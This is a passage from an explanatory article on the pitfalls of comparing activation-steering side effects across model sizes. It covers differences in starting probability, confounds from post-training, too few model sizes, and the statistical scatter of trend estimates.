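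Comparisons can also mislead when models start at different levels, as may have happened with refusal in Llama 2. In one of Billa's tests, the vector pointed correctly towards the word "she" but raised its probability by only about 1 percentage point, which Billa attributes to the word's starting probability of about 40%. Larger models' side effects will look worse if the models start closer to the maximum on the target behaviour, because they will need stronger steering to reach the same increase, and will look better if the models start closer to the maximum on the tests for side effects. Measuring in logits reduces both problems, as does choosing tasks on which all the models start at a similar level.

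Differences in post-training can also be mistaken for an effect of size. Wu and colleagues tested 17 models, including base models from Qwen and instruction-tuned models from Llama and Mistral, so they looked for a trend only within the Qwen3 series, where the models up to 14 billion parameters are all base models. A study of instruction-tuned models should ideally include the base version of each, to show whether the trend existed before tuning.

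The hardest problem to fix is the small number of sizes in each model family. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters across 16 combinations of method and dataset. The smaller model gave better results in eight, the larger in two, and the other six were inconclusive. This comparison is useful evidence about those two models, but it can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences in their training.

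Even four model sizes may be too few to establish a trend. In the invented example of selective damping, side effects fall by 2 units each time the model triples in size. If the four results scattered around that trend with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the 95% interval for the decline would be about 0.1 to 3.9 units, barely excluding zero. With a standard deviation of 3 units, the interval would run from a decline of nearly 8 units to a rise of nearly 4. More prompts wouldn't help if the scatter came from differences between training runs. Researchers would have to train several copies of the smaller models to measure that scatter, and repeat the comparison in other model families.
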